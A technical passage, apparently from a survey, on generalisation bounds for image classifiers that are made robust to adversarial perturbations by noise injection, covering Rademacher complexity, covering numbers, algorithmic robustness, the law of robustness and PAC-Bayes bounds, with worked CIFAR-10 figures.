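| $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.25$ | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
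|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.13 | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.330 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.805 | 0.544 | 0.127 |
| 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.800 | 0.646 | 0.342 |
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.768 | 0.667 | 0.472 |

The best noise level depends on the attack the defender expects. For $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.20, and raising it to 0.50 lowers guaranteed accuracy by nearly four points and accuracy without an attack by nine. For $\alpha = 0.5$, noise of 0.20 is far too weak. A defender who does not know the attack budget in advance has to choose which attacks to prepare for.

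Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern for randomised smoothing on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The best noise level rose from 0.25 for attacks of size 0.5 to 1.00 for attacks of size 3, while accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 44%. They compare this with adversarial training, where Tsipras and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy tend to have lower accuracy without an attack. In both defences the noise level $\sigma$ determines the trade-off between robustness and accuracy without an attack, and only better training under noise can improve the accuracy at a fixed $\sigma$.

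## From training sample to unseen data: the covering-number bound

The bounds on the adversarial gap start from the true risk, but a learner can compute only the empirical risk, which can be low because a network has memorised its training images. A guarantee under attack therefore also needs a bound on the generalisation gap. Pinot and colleagues (2022) prove one that holds for all TV-robust classifiers at once. It combines the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random noise, with the covering number, which measures how spread out the training images are.

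### Rademacher complexity

Toss a fair coin for each training example, and let $r_i$ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For a class $\mathcal{M}$ of randomised classifiers, the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses is

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M}}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\sup_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(m(x_i), y_i)\right].$$

The supremum measures how close a classifier in the class can come to being wrong on every "heads" example and right on every "tails" example. If the class contains a close match for most sequences of tosses, it can fit almost anything, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of a low risk.

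Three classes show the range of values on four training examples:

- A class with a single classifier has complexity 0, because the tosses average out.
- Suppose every classifier in the class has the same loss $c$ on all four examples, and $c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The best choice is $c = 1$ if heads outnumber tails and $c = 0$ otherwise. The sum is then 0.75 on average, and the complexity is 0.75/4, or about 0.19.
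- If the class can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers, the best classifier errs on exactly the "heads" examples. There are two of these on average, so the complexity is 1/2.

With more examples, the complexity of the second class shrinks roughly as $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, while that of the third stays at 1/2.

A standard theorem turns complexity into a bound on the generalisation gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every $m$ in the class satisfies

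$$\mathcal{R}(m) - \mathcal{R}_S(m) \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M}}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The inequality holds for every classifier in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. For the third class, the first term is 1, which makes the bound useless because a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

### Covering numbers

The covering number $N$ of the training inputs at radius $\alpha$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\alpha$ needed to contain them all. Pinot and colleagues call it an external covering number because the centres of the balls need not be training inputs.

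In the earlier example, the inputs are the points −1, 0 and +1 on a line. At radius 1, one ball centred on 0 covers them all. At radius 0.5, two balls cover them, one centred on −0.5 and one on +1. At radius 0.4, each point needs its own ball. Repeated inputs need no extra balls, so these numbers are the same for ten training examples and ten million. $N$ cannot exceed $n$, since one ball per training example always covers the sample.

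### The theorem and its proof

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of all classifiers that are $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust in TV, and let $N$ be the covering number of the training inputs at radius $\alpha$. Pinot and colleagues prove that

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{M}}) \le \sqrt{\frac{NK}{n}} + \epsilon.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. **Group the examples.** Assign each training image to the nearest of the $N$ ball centres, then split the images at each centre by label. This gives at most $NK$ groups.
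2. **Move each image to its centre.** The move is at most $\alpha$ long, so by TV-robustness it changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$. Even if every change had the sign that best fits the coin tosses, together they would add at most $\epsilon$ to the complexity.
3. **Bound each group.** After the move, all $n_g$ examples in a group have the same loss, as in the second class above. The group contributes this loss times the sum of its $r_i$, which is at most $|\sum r_i|$. The mean square of $\sum r_i$ is $n_g$, so the average of $|\sum r_i|$ is at most $\sqrt{n_g}$. This is a case of Khintchine's inequality.
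4. **Add up the groups.** By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\sum_g \sqrt{n_g} \le \sqrt{NK}\,\sqrt{\sum_g n_g} = \sqrt{NKn}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\sqrt{NK/n}$.

The bound in Step 3 is twice as large as necessary. The best loss for a group is 1 if heads outnumber tails and 0 otherwise, so the group contributes half the average of $|\sum r_i|$. The theorem therefore holds with $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{NK/n}$ in place of $\sqrt{NK/n}$. For Rényi-robust classifiers, Pinot and colleagues first convert $\epsilon$ to a TV limit and then apply the same result.

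Adding the bound on the adversarial gap, which is another $\epsilon$, gives

$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) - \mathcal{R}_S(m) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{NK}{n}} + 3\epsilon + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the risk under attack and the ordinary empirical risk, which the learner can estimate by running the classifier on the training images. An attack cannot lower the loss on the training sample, so the right-hand side also bounds the adversarial generalisation gap. The paper's introduction states the bound on the ordinary generalisation gap with $\epsilon$, but the theorems have $2\epsilon$ because the standard theorem doubles the complexity.

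For the adversarial generalisation gap alone, $2\epsilon$ is enough instead of $3\epsilon$. If $x$ is within $\alpha$ of a centre $c$, then $x + \tau$ is within $\alpha$ of $c + \tau$ for every perturbation $\tau$. The worst losses an attacker can cause at $x$ and at $c$ therefore differ by at most $\epsilon$, so the four steps also work for the loss under attack. The classifier must be defined at the shifted inputs, as a noise-injected network is.

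### The bound on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images and $K = 10$ labels. For Gaussian noise with $\alpha = \sigma$, $\epsilon$ is 0.383 and the term $3\epsilon$ is 1.15, so the bound is above 1 for any number of training images. It can drop below 1 only if $\alpha$ is less than about $0.86\sigma$.

The covering term, $2\sqrt{NK/n}$, is a separate obstacle. It is below 1 only if fewer than 1,250 balls cover the training set, an average of more than 40 images per ball.

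The exact $N$ depends on the distances between the images, but it must be close to the number of distinct photographs, because only near-copies can share a ball. Two images in the same ball of radius 0.5 are at most 1 apart in $\ell_2$ distance. Over 3,072 values, each between −1 and 1, that is a root-mean-square difference of 0.018, or 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Brightening a photograph by three steps moves it by 1.3, too far for the two versions to share a ball. If every image needs its own ball, $2\sqrt{NK/n}$ is $2\sqrt{10}$, or 6.3, and it stays there as the training set grows, because $N$ grows with $n$.

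Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the training images fill the whole cube, and the number of balls needed to cover it grows exponentially with $d$. They conclude that the bound is uninformative for small $\alpha$ and high dimension. Since $N$ cannot exceed $n$, the covering term itself does not become exponentially large. However, the term starts to shrink only once $N$ levels off, and the number of training images needed for that grows exponentially with $d$.

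Covering the images takes fewer balls if they lie near a low-dimensional surface. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) assumes a covering number of $(C/\rho)^k$ for a regular $k$-dimensional surface, where $\rho$ is the radius of the balls and $C$ is a constant that depends on the surface. If $C$ is ten times the radius, a three-dimensional surface needs 1,000 balls, which is within the limit of 1,250, but a four-dimensional one needs 10,000.

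### Choosing a smaller covering radius

The theorem uses the attack budget $\alpha$ as the covering radius, but with Gaussian noise the two can differ. The noise makes a classifier robust at every radius $\rho$ at once, with $\epsilon(\rho) = 2\Phi(\rho/2\sigma) - 1$. Only the adversarial gap depends on the attack, so the combined bound becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{N(\rho)K}{n}} + 2\epsilon(\rho) + \epsilon(\alpha) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

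where $N(\rho)$ is the covering number at radius $\rho$. A smaller radius reduces $\epsilon(\rho)$ but requires more balls.

For the points on the line, three balls of radius 0 cover the data, and any classifier has $\epsilon(0) = 0$. The generalisation gap is then at most $2\sqrt{6/n}$ plus the confidence term. This bound tends to zero as the sample grows, so every classifier generalises when there are only a few distinct inputs.

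The smaller radius does not make the bound useful on CIFAR-10. The table uses $\alpha = \sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The third column gives the largest number of balls for which the bound stays below 1. The last column gives the largest root-mean-square difference between two images in the same ball, in steps of the 0-to-255 scale.

| Covering radius $\rho$ | $2\epsilon(\rho)$ | Most balls allowed | Largest difference within a ball |
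|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.766 | none | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.395 | 52 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 241 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 336 | 0.2 |

As the radius shrinks to zero, the limit rises only to 448 balls, while the number needed rises to the number of distinct images. The sharper constant from step 3 would allow four times as many balls, which is still far too few.

A larger radius with more noise does not work either. If a few hundred balls of radius 5 could cover the training set, images in the same ball would differ by up to 23 steps per value. Keeping $2\epsilon(\rho)$ at 0.159 would then require noise with $\sigma = 25$, more than twelve times the full range from black to white.

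### Robust classifiers that memorise

A better proof could not fix this, because some TV-robust classifiers really do generalise badly. Suppose that any two training images are more than 2 apart, a root-mean-square difference of 4.6 steps per value. Consider a classifier with the following rules:

- On a training image, it gives the correct label with probability 1.
- Elsewhere within 0.5 of a training image, it gives that image's label with probability 0.58 and otherwise picks one of the ten labels uniformly.
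- Between 0.5 and 1 from a training image, it does the same with probability 0.16 in place of 0.58.
- Everywhere else, it picks a label uniformly.

Any two inputs within 0.5 of each other have output distributions with a TV distance of at most 0.378. The classifier therefore meets the same condition as a network with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, for which $\epsilon = 0.383$. The classifier's empirical risk is 0, but its risk is 0.9 on any image more than 1 away from every training image. No bound that covers all TV-robust classifiers can be much below 0.9 on such data.

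Restricting the class to networks with Gaussian noise doesn't remove the difficulty. If the training images are more than 5 apart, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves an image closer to a given other training image than to the original with probability at most $\Phi(-5)$, about 3 in 10 million. The probability that this happens for any of the 49,999 other images is at most 1.5%. A network that gives a noisy image the label of the nearest training image therefore reproduces any labels we assign to the training set, even random ones, at least 98.5% of the time. The Rademacher complexity of all noise-injected classifiers is then at least 0.48, and twice that is close to 1.

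A useful bound must therefore depend on something that separates trained networks from these memorisers, such as the training method or, as in PAC-Bayes bounds, the classifier it produced. Pinot and colleagues likewise suggest designing narrower subclasses of robust classifiers to avoid the dependence on dimension.

### Fixed partitions and algorithmic robustness

The idea that robustness implies generalisation predates this work. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, introduced algorithmic robustness, a property of the learning algorithm. Divide the space of labelled examples into $M$ cells before seeing the data. The algorithm is robust if, for the classifier it learns, the losses on a training example and on any other example in the same cell differ by at most $\epsilon$. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

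$$|\mathcal{R}(m) - \mathcal{R}_S(m)| \le \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The risk is the average loss in each cell, weighted by the cell's probability and summed over the cells. Replacing the average loss in each cell with the losses of its training examples changes the risk by at most $\epsilon$. A known inequality for multinomial counts shows that replacing the cells' true probabilities with their shares of the training sample changes the risk by at most the second term.

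TV-robust classifiers satisfy this condition if the cells have diameter at most $\alpha$ and each contains only one label. The resulting bound needs only one $\epsilon$, because it compares a training image directly with a new image in the same cell. The proof by Pinot and colleagues instead compares each image with a ball centre, and the balls have twice the diameter.

However, the cells must fill the entire input space. A grid that divides each colour value into ten intervals has $10^{3072}$ cells for CIFAR-10. Xu and Mannor noted that their proof does not extend directly to partitions that adapt to the training sample, and left that case as an open problem. Pinot and colleagues cover only the training images, which limits the count to at most $n$. But they need a supremum over the whole class of robust classifiers, whereas Xu and Mannor need the condition only for the classifier that the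 algorithm learned.

The two kinds of robustness also apply to different classifiers. An algorithm that labels each cell by majority vote among its training examples is algorithmically robust with $\epsilon = 0$. But it is deterministic, so it is not TV-robust with any $\epsilon$ below 1 unless it gives every image the same label. For deterministic neural networks, Xu and Mannor derive robustness from limits on the weights. Their constant in general grows exponentially with the number of layers, unlike the $\epsilon$ from injected noise.

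Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness requires that the average loss on almost any fresh sample is not much higher than on the training sample, which is close to the definition of generalising. The result does not imply that a classifier must withstand small changes to its inputs to generalise.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, greatly reduced the dependence on the number of cells. Let $T$ be the number of cells that contain at least one training example. For losses up to 1, they replace the second term of the bound with

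$$(\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T\ln(2M/\delta)}{n}.$$

The main idea is to bound the total probability of the empty cells instead of estimating each one separately. The cell probabilities add up to 1, so a lower bound on the total probability of the occupied cells gives an upper bound on that of the empty ones. The number of cells $M$ then appears only inside a logarithm.

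Kawaguchi and colleagues compared $T$ with $M$ on CIFAR-10 and other image benchmarks, using a grid of width 0.1 on values from 0 to 1, and found that $T$ was far smaller. They did not compare the values of the resulting bounds. With $10^{3072}$ cells for each of ten labels, $\ln(2M/\delta)$ is about 7,080 at $\delta = 0.05$. For $n = 50{,}000$, the two terms add up to 1.19 even if all the training examples fall into a single cell, so the bound is uninformative despite being an exponential improvement on the older one.

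They also tried coarser partitions. One reduces each image to three weighted averages of its pixel values, with random positive weights, and divides the space of these averages into cells. The training images occupied fewer than 30 cells, few enough to bring the two terms below 1 even after a further split by label. However, images in the same cell may have little in common beyond their overall brightness, so their losses may differ widely and $\epsilon$ may be near 1. The choice of partition involves the same trade-off as the choice of covering radius.

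### Dimension in deterministic classes

Results on deterministic classifiers seem to suggest the opposite, since they show that generalising under attack is hard in high dimensions. Pinot and colleagues cite the $\sqrt{d}$ result of Schmidt and co-authors for Gaussian data, along with work by Khim and Loh, by Yin and co-authors, and by Awasthi and co-authors, who use Rademacher complexity to study linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. The adversarial generalisation gap depends on the dimension in these classes too.

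Linear classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1, show where the dimension comes from. The classifier scores an image by $\langle w, x\rangle$, and its margin $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is positive when the answer is right. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reduce every margin by $\alpha\|w\|_1$. If $w$ has $\ell_2$ length at most 1, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $\sqrt{d}$, and the attack can increase the Rademacher complexity of the margins by as much as $\alpha\sqrt{d/n}$. An $\ell_2$ attacker can increase it by at most $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. For CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1 and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, the increase is at most $1.74/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.008. This affects error rates noticeably only if the margins are also small.

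For a class this narrow, dimension contributes a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to the bound, and more data reduces the bound. The class of all TV-robust classifiers is so broad that the factor becomes exponential in $d$.

The covering-number bound is consistent with this, because it depends on the dimension through $N$. Two draws from the same Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate are about $s\sqrt{2d}$ apart. For $s = 0.1$ and $d = 3072$ this distance is 7.8, so at radius 0.5 every training example needs its own ball. The bound is therefore uninformative on this kind of data, for which Schmidt et al. found that generalisation under attack is hard. Pinot et al. conclude that if a few balls cover the data, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to the terms in $\epsilon$.

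### The law of robustness

Another line of research concerns how large a model must be to fit its training data and also be robust. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) applies to regression, where the model predicts a number. Under assumptions on the data, a model needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions with error below the noise level and have an output that changes slowly with the input. Fitting the data alone takes only about $n$ parameters.

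von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to deterministic classifiers, whose outputs jump from one label to another. They measure robustness by class stability $S$, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of two-label classifiers that all have stability above $S$, with $\ln|\mathcal{F}| \ge n$ and mild conditions on the decision regions, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times

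$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},\ \frac{\sqrt{c}}{S}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}|}{nd}},\ 2e^{-dS^2/(8c)}\right\}.$$

For a network with $p$ parameters of limited precision, $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is roughly proportional to $p$. If the network's training risk is clearly below the lowest true risk in its class, and that lowest risk is not zero, its stability is at most of the order of $\sqrt{cp/(nd)}$. High stability therefore requires $p$ to be of the order of $nd$, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants.

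A high dimension $d$ improves this bound but worsens the covering-number bound, because this bound assumes isoperimetry. Under that assumption, a function that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance differs from its average by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$. The signed distance to a decision boundary is such a function, with $L = 1$. In high dimensions it hardly varies, so a classifier with high stability gives nearly all inputs the same label and cannot fit random labels. Real data with several classes would need a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, an extension that von Berg and colleagues mention.

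The constant $c$ also depends on the dimension. For Gaussian data with standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, $c = ds^2$, and the required number of parameters is of order $n(S/s)^2$. This is of order $nd$ only when the stability $S$ is comparable to the length of a typical input, $s\sqrt{d}$. When $S$ is about $s$, it is of order $n$. Attacks on images are usually tiny compared with the images themselves, so robustness to them may require far fewer than $nd$ parameters.

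In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, von Berg and colleagues found that stability rose with network width and correlated with test accuracy, while traditional measures based on weight size were largely uninformative. These results fit their theory, but wider networks also differ in other ways, so the experiments do not show that stability caused the higher accuracy.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to generalisation under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study this for regression with squared loss and an $\ell_2$ attacker. Let $v$ be the variance of the noise in the targets, which no model can predict, and let $\hat{R}$ be the model's training loss without an attack. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an attack of size $\alpha$ can raise the training loss to at most $(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + L\alpha)^2$. The expected loss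 on unseen data is at least $v$, with or without an attack. The adversarial generalisation gap is therefore at least

$$v - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + L\alpha\right)^2.$$

With $v = 0.25$, $\hat{R} = 0.04$ and $L\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A model that fits noise and changes slowly looks robust on its training data but cannot do as well on unseen data.

More and colleagues then ask how steep a model must be to fit noisy data in this way when the data can have any distribution. Earlier work had shown that $L$ must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$ without an attacker, and More and colleagues prove the same order for the loss under attack. This requirement is very weak in high dimensions: for CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.0035, and doubling it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. When they restrict the analysis to models with a small error, the bound on $L$ does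 depend on the size of the attack.

Their analysis also uses a covering number, but of models instead of images. For models that change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, their upper bound on the logarithm of the covering number grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. This applies to noise injection, because Gaussian noise limits the change in each label's probability to at most about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Covering the classifiers instead of the training images therefore still gives an exponential dependence on dimension, unless one assumes more about the data or the network.

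## Other generalisation bounds: PAC-Bayes and fixing the random draws in advance

The covering-number bound must hold for every TV-robust classifier at once, including those that memorise their training images. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the model that training produces, and they weaken as that model moves further from its starting point. These bounds apply to classifiers that choose a model at random instead of adding noise to the image.

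### Choosing the model at random

The learner fixes a *prior* $P$, a probability distribution over models, before seeing the training sample. Training then produces a *posterior* $Q$, a distribution over the same models which favours those that fit the data. The *Gibbs classifier* draws a new model $h$ from $Q$ for each prediction and returns $h(x)$. This is a randomised classifier in the sense used so far, because $m(x)$ gives each label the total probability of the models that predict it. The coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is a Gibbs classifier whose posterior puts all its probability on those two models.

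Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, build on a classic bound by David McAllester. Write $\mathcal{R}(Q)$ and $\mathcal{R}_S(Q)$ for the risk and the empirical risk of the Gibbs classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}(Q) \le \mathcal{R}_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{D_1(Q, P) + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

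$D_1$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between two distributions over models. The formula contains neither the number of models nor the dimension of the images. The table gives the square-root term for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Divergence $D_1(Q, P)$ | $n = 5{,}000$ | $n = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.318 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 1.001 | 0.316 |

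For neural networks, the usual prior and posterior are Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and their centres are $w_0$ and $w$, the divergence is $\|w - w_0\|_2^2/(2\sigma_w^2)$, the same formula as for two noisy images. When training moves the centre by a distance of 10 and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, the divergence is 5,000, which adds 0.22 to the empirical risk at $n = 50{,}000$. Doubling $\sigma_w$ reduces the divergence to 1,250 and the added term to 0.11, but the network must then perform well with noisier weights.

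The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any function $\varphi$ of the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}[\varphi(h)] \le D_1(Q, P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

Let $\varphi(h)$ be $n$ times the divergence between a coin with bias $\mathcal{R}_S(h)$ and a coin with bias $\mathcal{R}(h)$. For each model, the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over samples is at most $n+1$. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same bound holds after averaging over the prior as well. By Markov's inequality, the average of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over the prior exceeds $(n+1)/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$ over the sample. Jensen's inequality then bounds the divergence between the two coins for the Gibbs classifier, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into the square-root bound above.

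Skipping the last step gives a much tighter bound when the empirical risk is low. With an empirical risk of 0.01, a divergence of 100 and $n = 5{,}000$, the square-root version bounds the risk by 0.116, and the version with the two coins bounds it by 0.047.

The divergence must also be large when a posterior memorises random labels. Suppose a posterior reproduces random labels from ten classes on all 50,000 training images. Its true risk is 0.9 and its empirical risk is 0, so the bound can hold only if $D_1(Q, P)$ is at least about $n \ln 10$, or 115,000, which is the amount of information in the labels.

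### Bounds under attack that one can compute

McAllester's bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including each model's loss under its own worst attack. Averaging that loss over $Q$ gives the risk against an attacker who chooses the attack after the model is drawn, which is at least as large as the adversarial risk. The bound is hard to compute because its empirical term requires the exact worst attack on every training image.

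Viallard and colleagues replace the worst attack with random perturbations. They study a majority vote of models, weighted by $Q$, on problems with two labels. Their *averaged adversarial risk* is the probability that the vote mislabels an image after one perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution. A stricter version draws many perturbations and counts an error if the vote mislabels the image under any of them. Neither risk exceeds the true adversarial risk. When the vote errs, models with at least half the weight err too, so the vote's risk is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. Perturbed copies of one image are not independent, so the bound on the averaged risk depends only on the number of original images, and drawing more perturbations per image does not tighten it.

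In their experiments the models are decision trees that gradient methods can train. One task is to tell 1 from 7 in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, under attacks of $\ell_2$ length 1. They train the trees and the prior on about 7,000 images, then choose the posterior by minimising the bound on a separate 5,000. They generate perturbations by running projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack made of repeated small gradient steps, against the prior's vote and adding uniform noise of up to 0.01 per pixel. The table gives the results for trees that each vote for a single label.

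| Training | Averaged risk on test images | Bound | Risk with 100 perturbations | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.801 |
| Uniform noise | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.531 |
| Attacked images | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 |

The stricter bound contains a TV term that measures how much the most damaging perturbation varies from tree to tree. When the trees give graded scores instead of votes, this term raises the last bound in the table from 0.143 to 1.389, although the measured risk barely changes.

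These bounds are below 1, so they give real guarantees, but for a weaker attacker than the definition of adversarial risk allows, because the perturbations target the prior's vote rather than the final one. An ordinary PGD attack gave a risk of 0.028 for the vote trained on attacked images, well below the bound of 0.065. But for the undefended vote, the ordinary attack gave a risk of 0.245, less than the averaged risk of 0.263. In theory the true adversarial risk is above the averaged risk, which suggests that the ordinary attack missed some successful perturbations.

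Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, object that such a bound limits only a lower bound on the adversarial loss. They bound the loss itself, against an $\ell_2$ attacker who knows the drawn weights. Each network drawn from $Q$ labels many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent label. A training image counts as correct only if this label is right and its share of the copies is large enough to guarantee that no attack within the budget can succeed. If the budget equals the noise's standard deviation, the label must be assigned to at least 84% of the noisy copies. All other images count as errors, so this loss is never below the true adversarial loss, and one can estimate it by sampling.

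The PAC-Bayes bound then extends the estimate to unseen data. If 30% of the training images count as errors, the divergence is 1,000 and $n = 50{,}000$, the adversarial risk is at most about 0.40, plus a small allowance for the sampling. Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds below 1 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and describe them as the first such bounds for neural networks under attack. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes certificates from training data alone for a much simpler model.

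The input noise matters because random weights on their own make a network easier to attack. For a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, an $\ell_2$ attack of size $\alpha$ can change the score by $\alpha\|w\|_2$. Adding noise with $\sigma_w = 0.1$ to each of 3,072 weights raises the typical length of $w$ from 1 to about 5.6, so an attack of size 0.5 can change the score by 2.8 instead of 0.5. Mustafa and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models. Input noise can offset the added vulnerability because the limit it sets on the attack's effect does not depend on the weights.

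### Margins, weight norms and the training rules they suggest

PAC-Bayes can also give bounds for a network with fixed weights. The random weights then appear only in the proof. A network's *margin* on an image is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Neyshabur and co-authors showed that if random noise on the weights changes no score by $\gamma/4$ or more, with probability at least one half, then the risk of the noiseless network is at most

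$$\text{share of training images with margin at most } \gamma \ +\ 4\sqrt{\frac{D_1(Q,P) + \ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

More weight noise lowers the divergence but changes the scores more. The amount of noise the margin allows depends on each layer's spectral norm $\|W_l\|_2$, the greatest factor by which the layer's matrix can stretch a vector. Each layer can multiply the changes from earlier layers by up to this factor, so the bound contains the product of the norms.

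Extending this to attacked images looked difficult because two networks with slightly different weights can have very different worst attacks. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, solved the problem by comparing the worst margins instead of the attacks. If the margins of two networks differ by at most some amount at every point of a ball, their lowest margins over the ball also differ by at most that amount. For $L$ layers with at most $h$ units each, inputs of length at most $B$ and an $\ell_2$ attacker, the difference between the adversarial risk and the share of training images whose margin an attack can bring down to $\gamma$ or below is of order

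$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\alpha)^2 L^2 h \ln(Lh)\, C + \ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad C = \prod_{l} \|W_l\|_2^2\, \sum_{l} \frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2},$$

where $\|W_l\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives back the bound for ordinary risk. CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1 have a length of at most 55.4, so an attack of size 0.5 raises the bound by less than 1%.

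The measured adversarial generalisation gap, however, can reach 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, far more than the ordinary gap. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the difference probably comes from $C$, because training on attacked images produces different weights. But their bound on CIFAR-10 is about $6 \times 10^{10}$, while the gap they measured is 51%, so the bound is weak evidence about what causes the gap.

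Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add noise of the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights and the image, and take a majority vote over both. Their bound on the vote's risk holds under any attack within a radius that depends on the image. If the winning label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, the radius is

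$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}.$$

For $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this radius is $1.01\sigma$, compared with $1.28\sigma$ from the Neyman-Pearson argument. The theorem uses the largest $\sigma$ for which the noise changes the scores by at most a fixed fraction of the margin. A larger $\gamma$ therefore allows more noise, which increases the radius and lowers the divergence. Larger spectral norms have the opposite effect.

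The formula allows very little noise. For ten layers of 512 units, with spectral norms and margin all equal to 1 and CIFAR-10 pixel values between 0 and 1, it gives $\sigma \approx 10^{-7}$. The generalisation term is then above 100,000, ignoring constants. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instead used the largest $\sigma$ that lowered accuracy by about 5% (2% on MNIST). The certified radii they report are therefore far larger than those in the theorem, and the generalisation bound does not cover them.

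Lower spectral norms improve both the bound and the certified radius, but computing them for every layer during training takes a lot of computation. The squared spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is at most the largest row sum of $|WW^\top|$, and each entry of $WW^\top$ is the product of two row lengths and the cosine of the angle between the rows. Weight decay already limits the lengths, so Jin and colleagues penalise the cosines. To estimate these with little computation, they remove the nonlinear steps from the network, feed in Gaussian noise and measure how strongly the outputs correlate. The penalty added between 0.5% and 3.3% to training time. They report a "modest increase" in certified radius on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but too strong a penalty reduced training accuracy.

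The previous proofs use independent noise on each weight. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, drop this assumption and derive a bound for adversarially trained networks that includes the correlations between weights. Their training rule penalises the squared size of the correlation matrix, which they estimate from how the outputs of each layer vary together. They report better robustness and generalisation, whether they use the penalty alone or add it to other forms of adversarial training. The penalty could produce these gains even if the bound were loose.

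### Bounds from mutual information

The PAC-Bayes bound depends on how well the prior anticipates the posterior. The best fixed prior, on average over training samples, is the average of all the posteriors that training could produce. The expected divergence from this prior is the mutual information $I(S; W)$ between the sample $S$ and the learned weights $W$, which measures how much the weights reveal about the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, a bound by Xu and Raginsky limits the expected generalisation gap to

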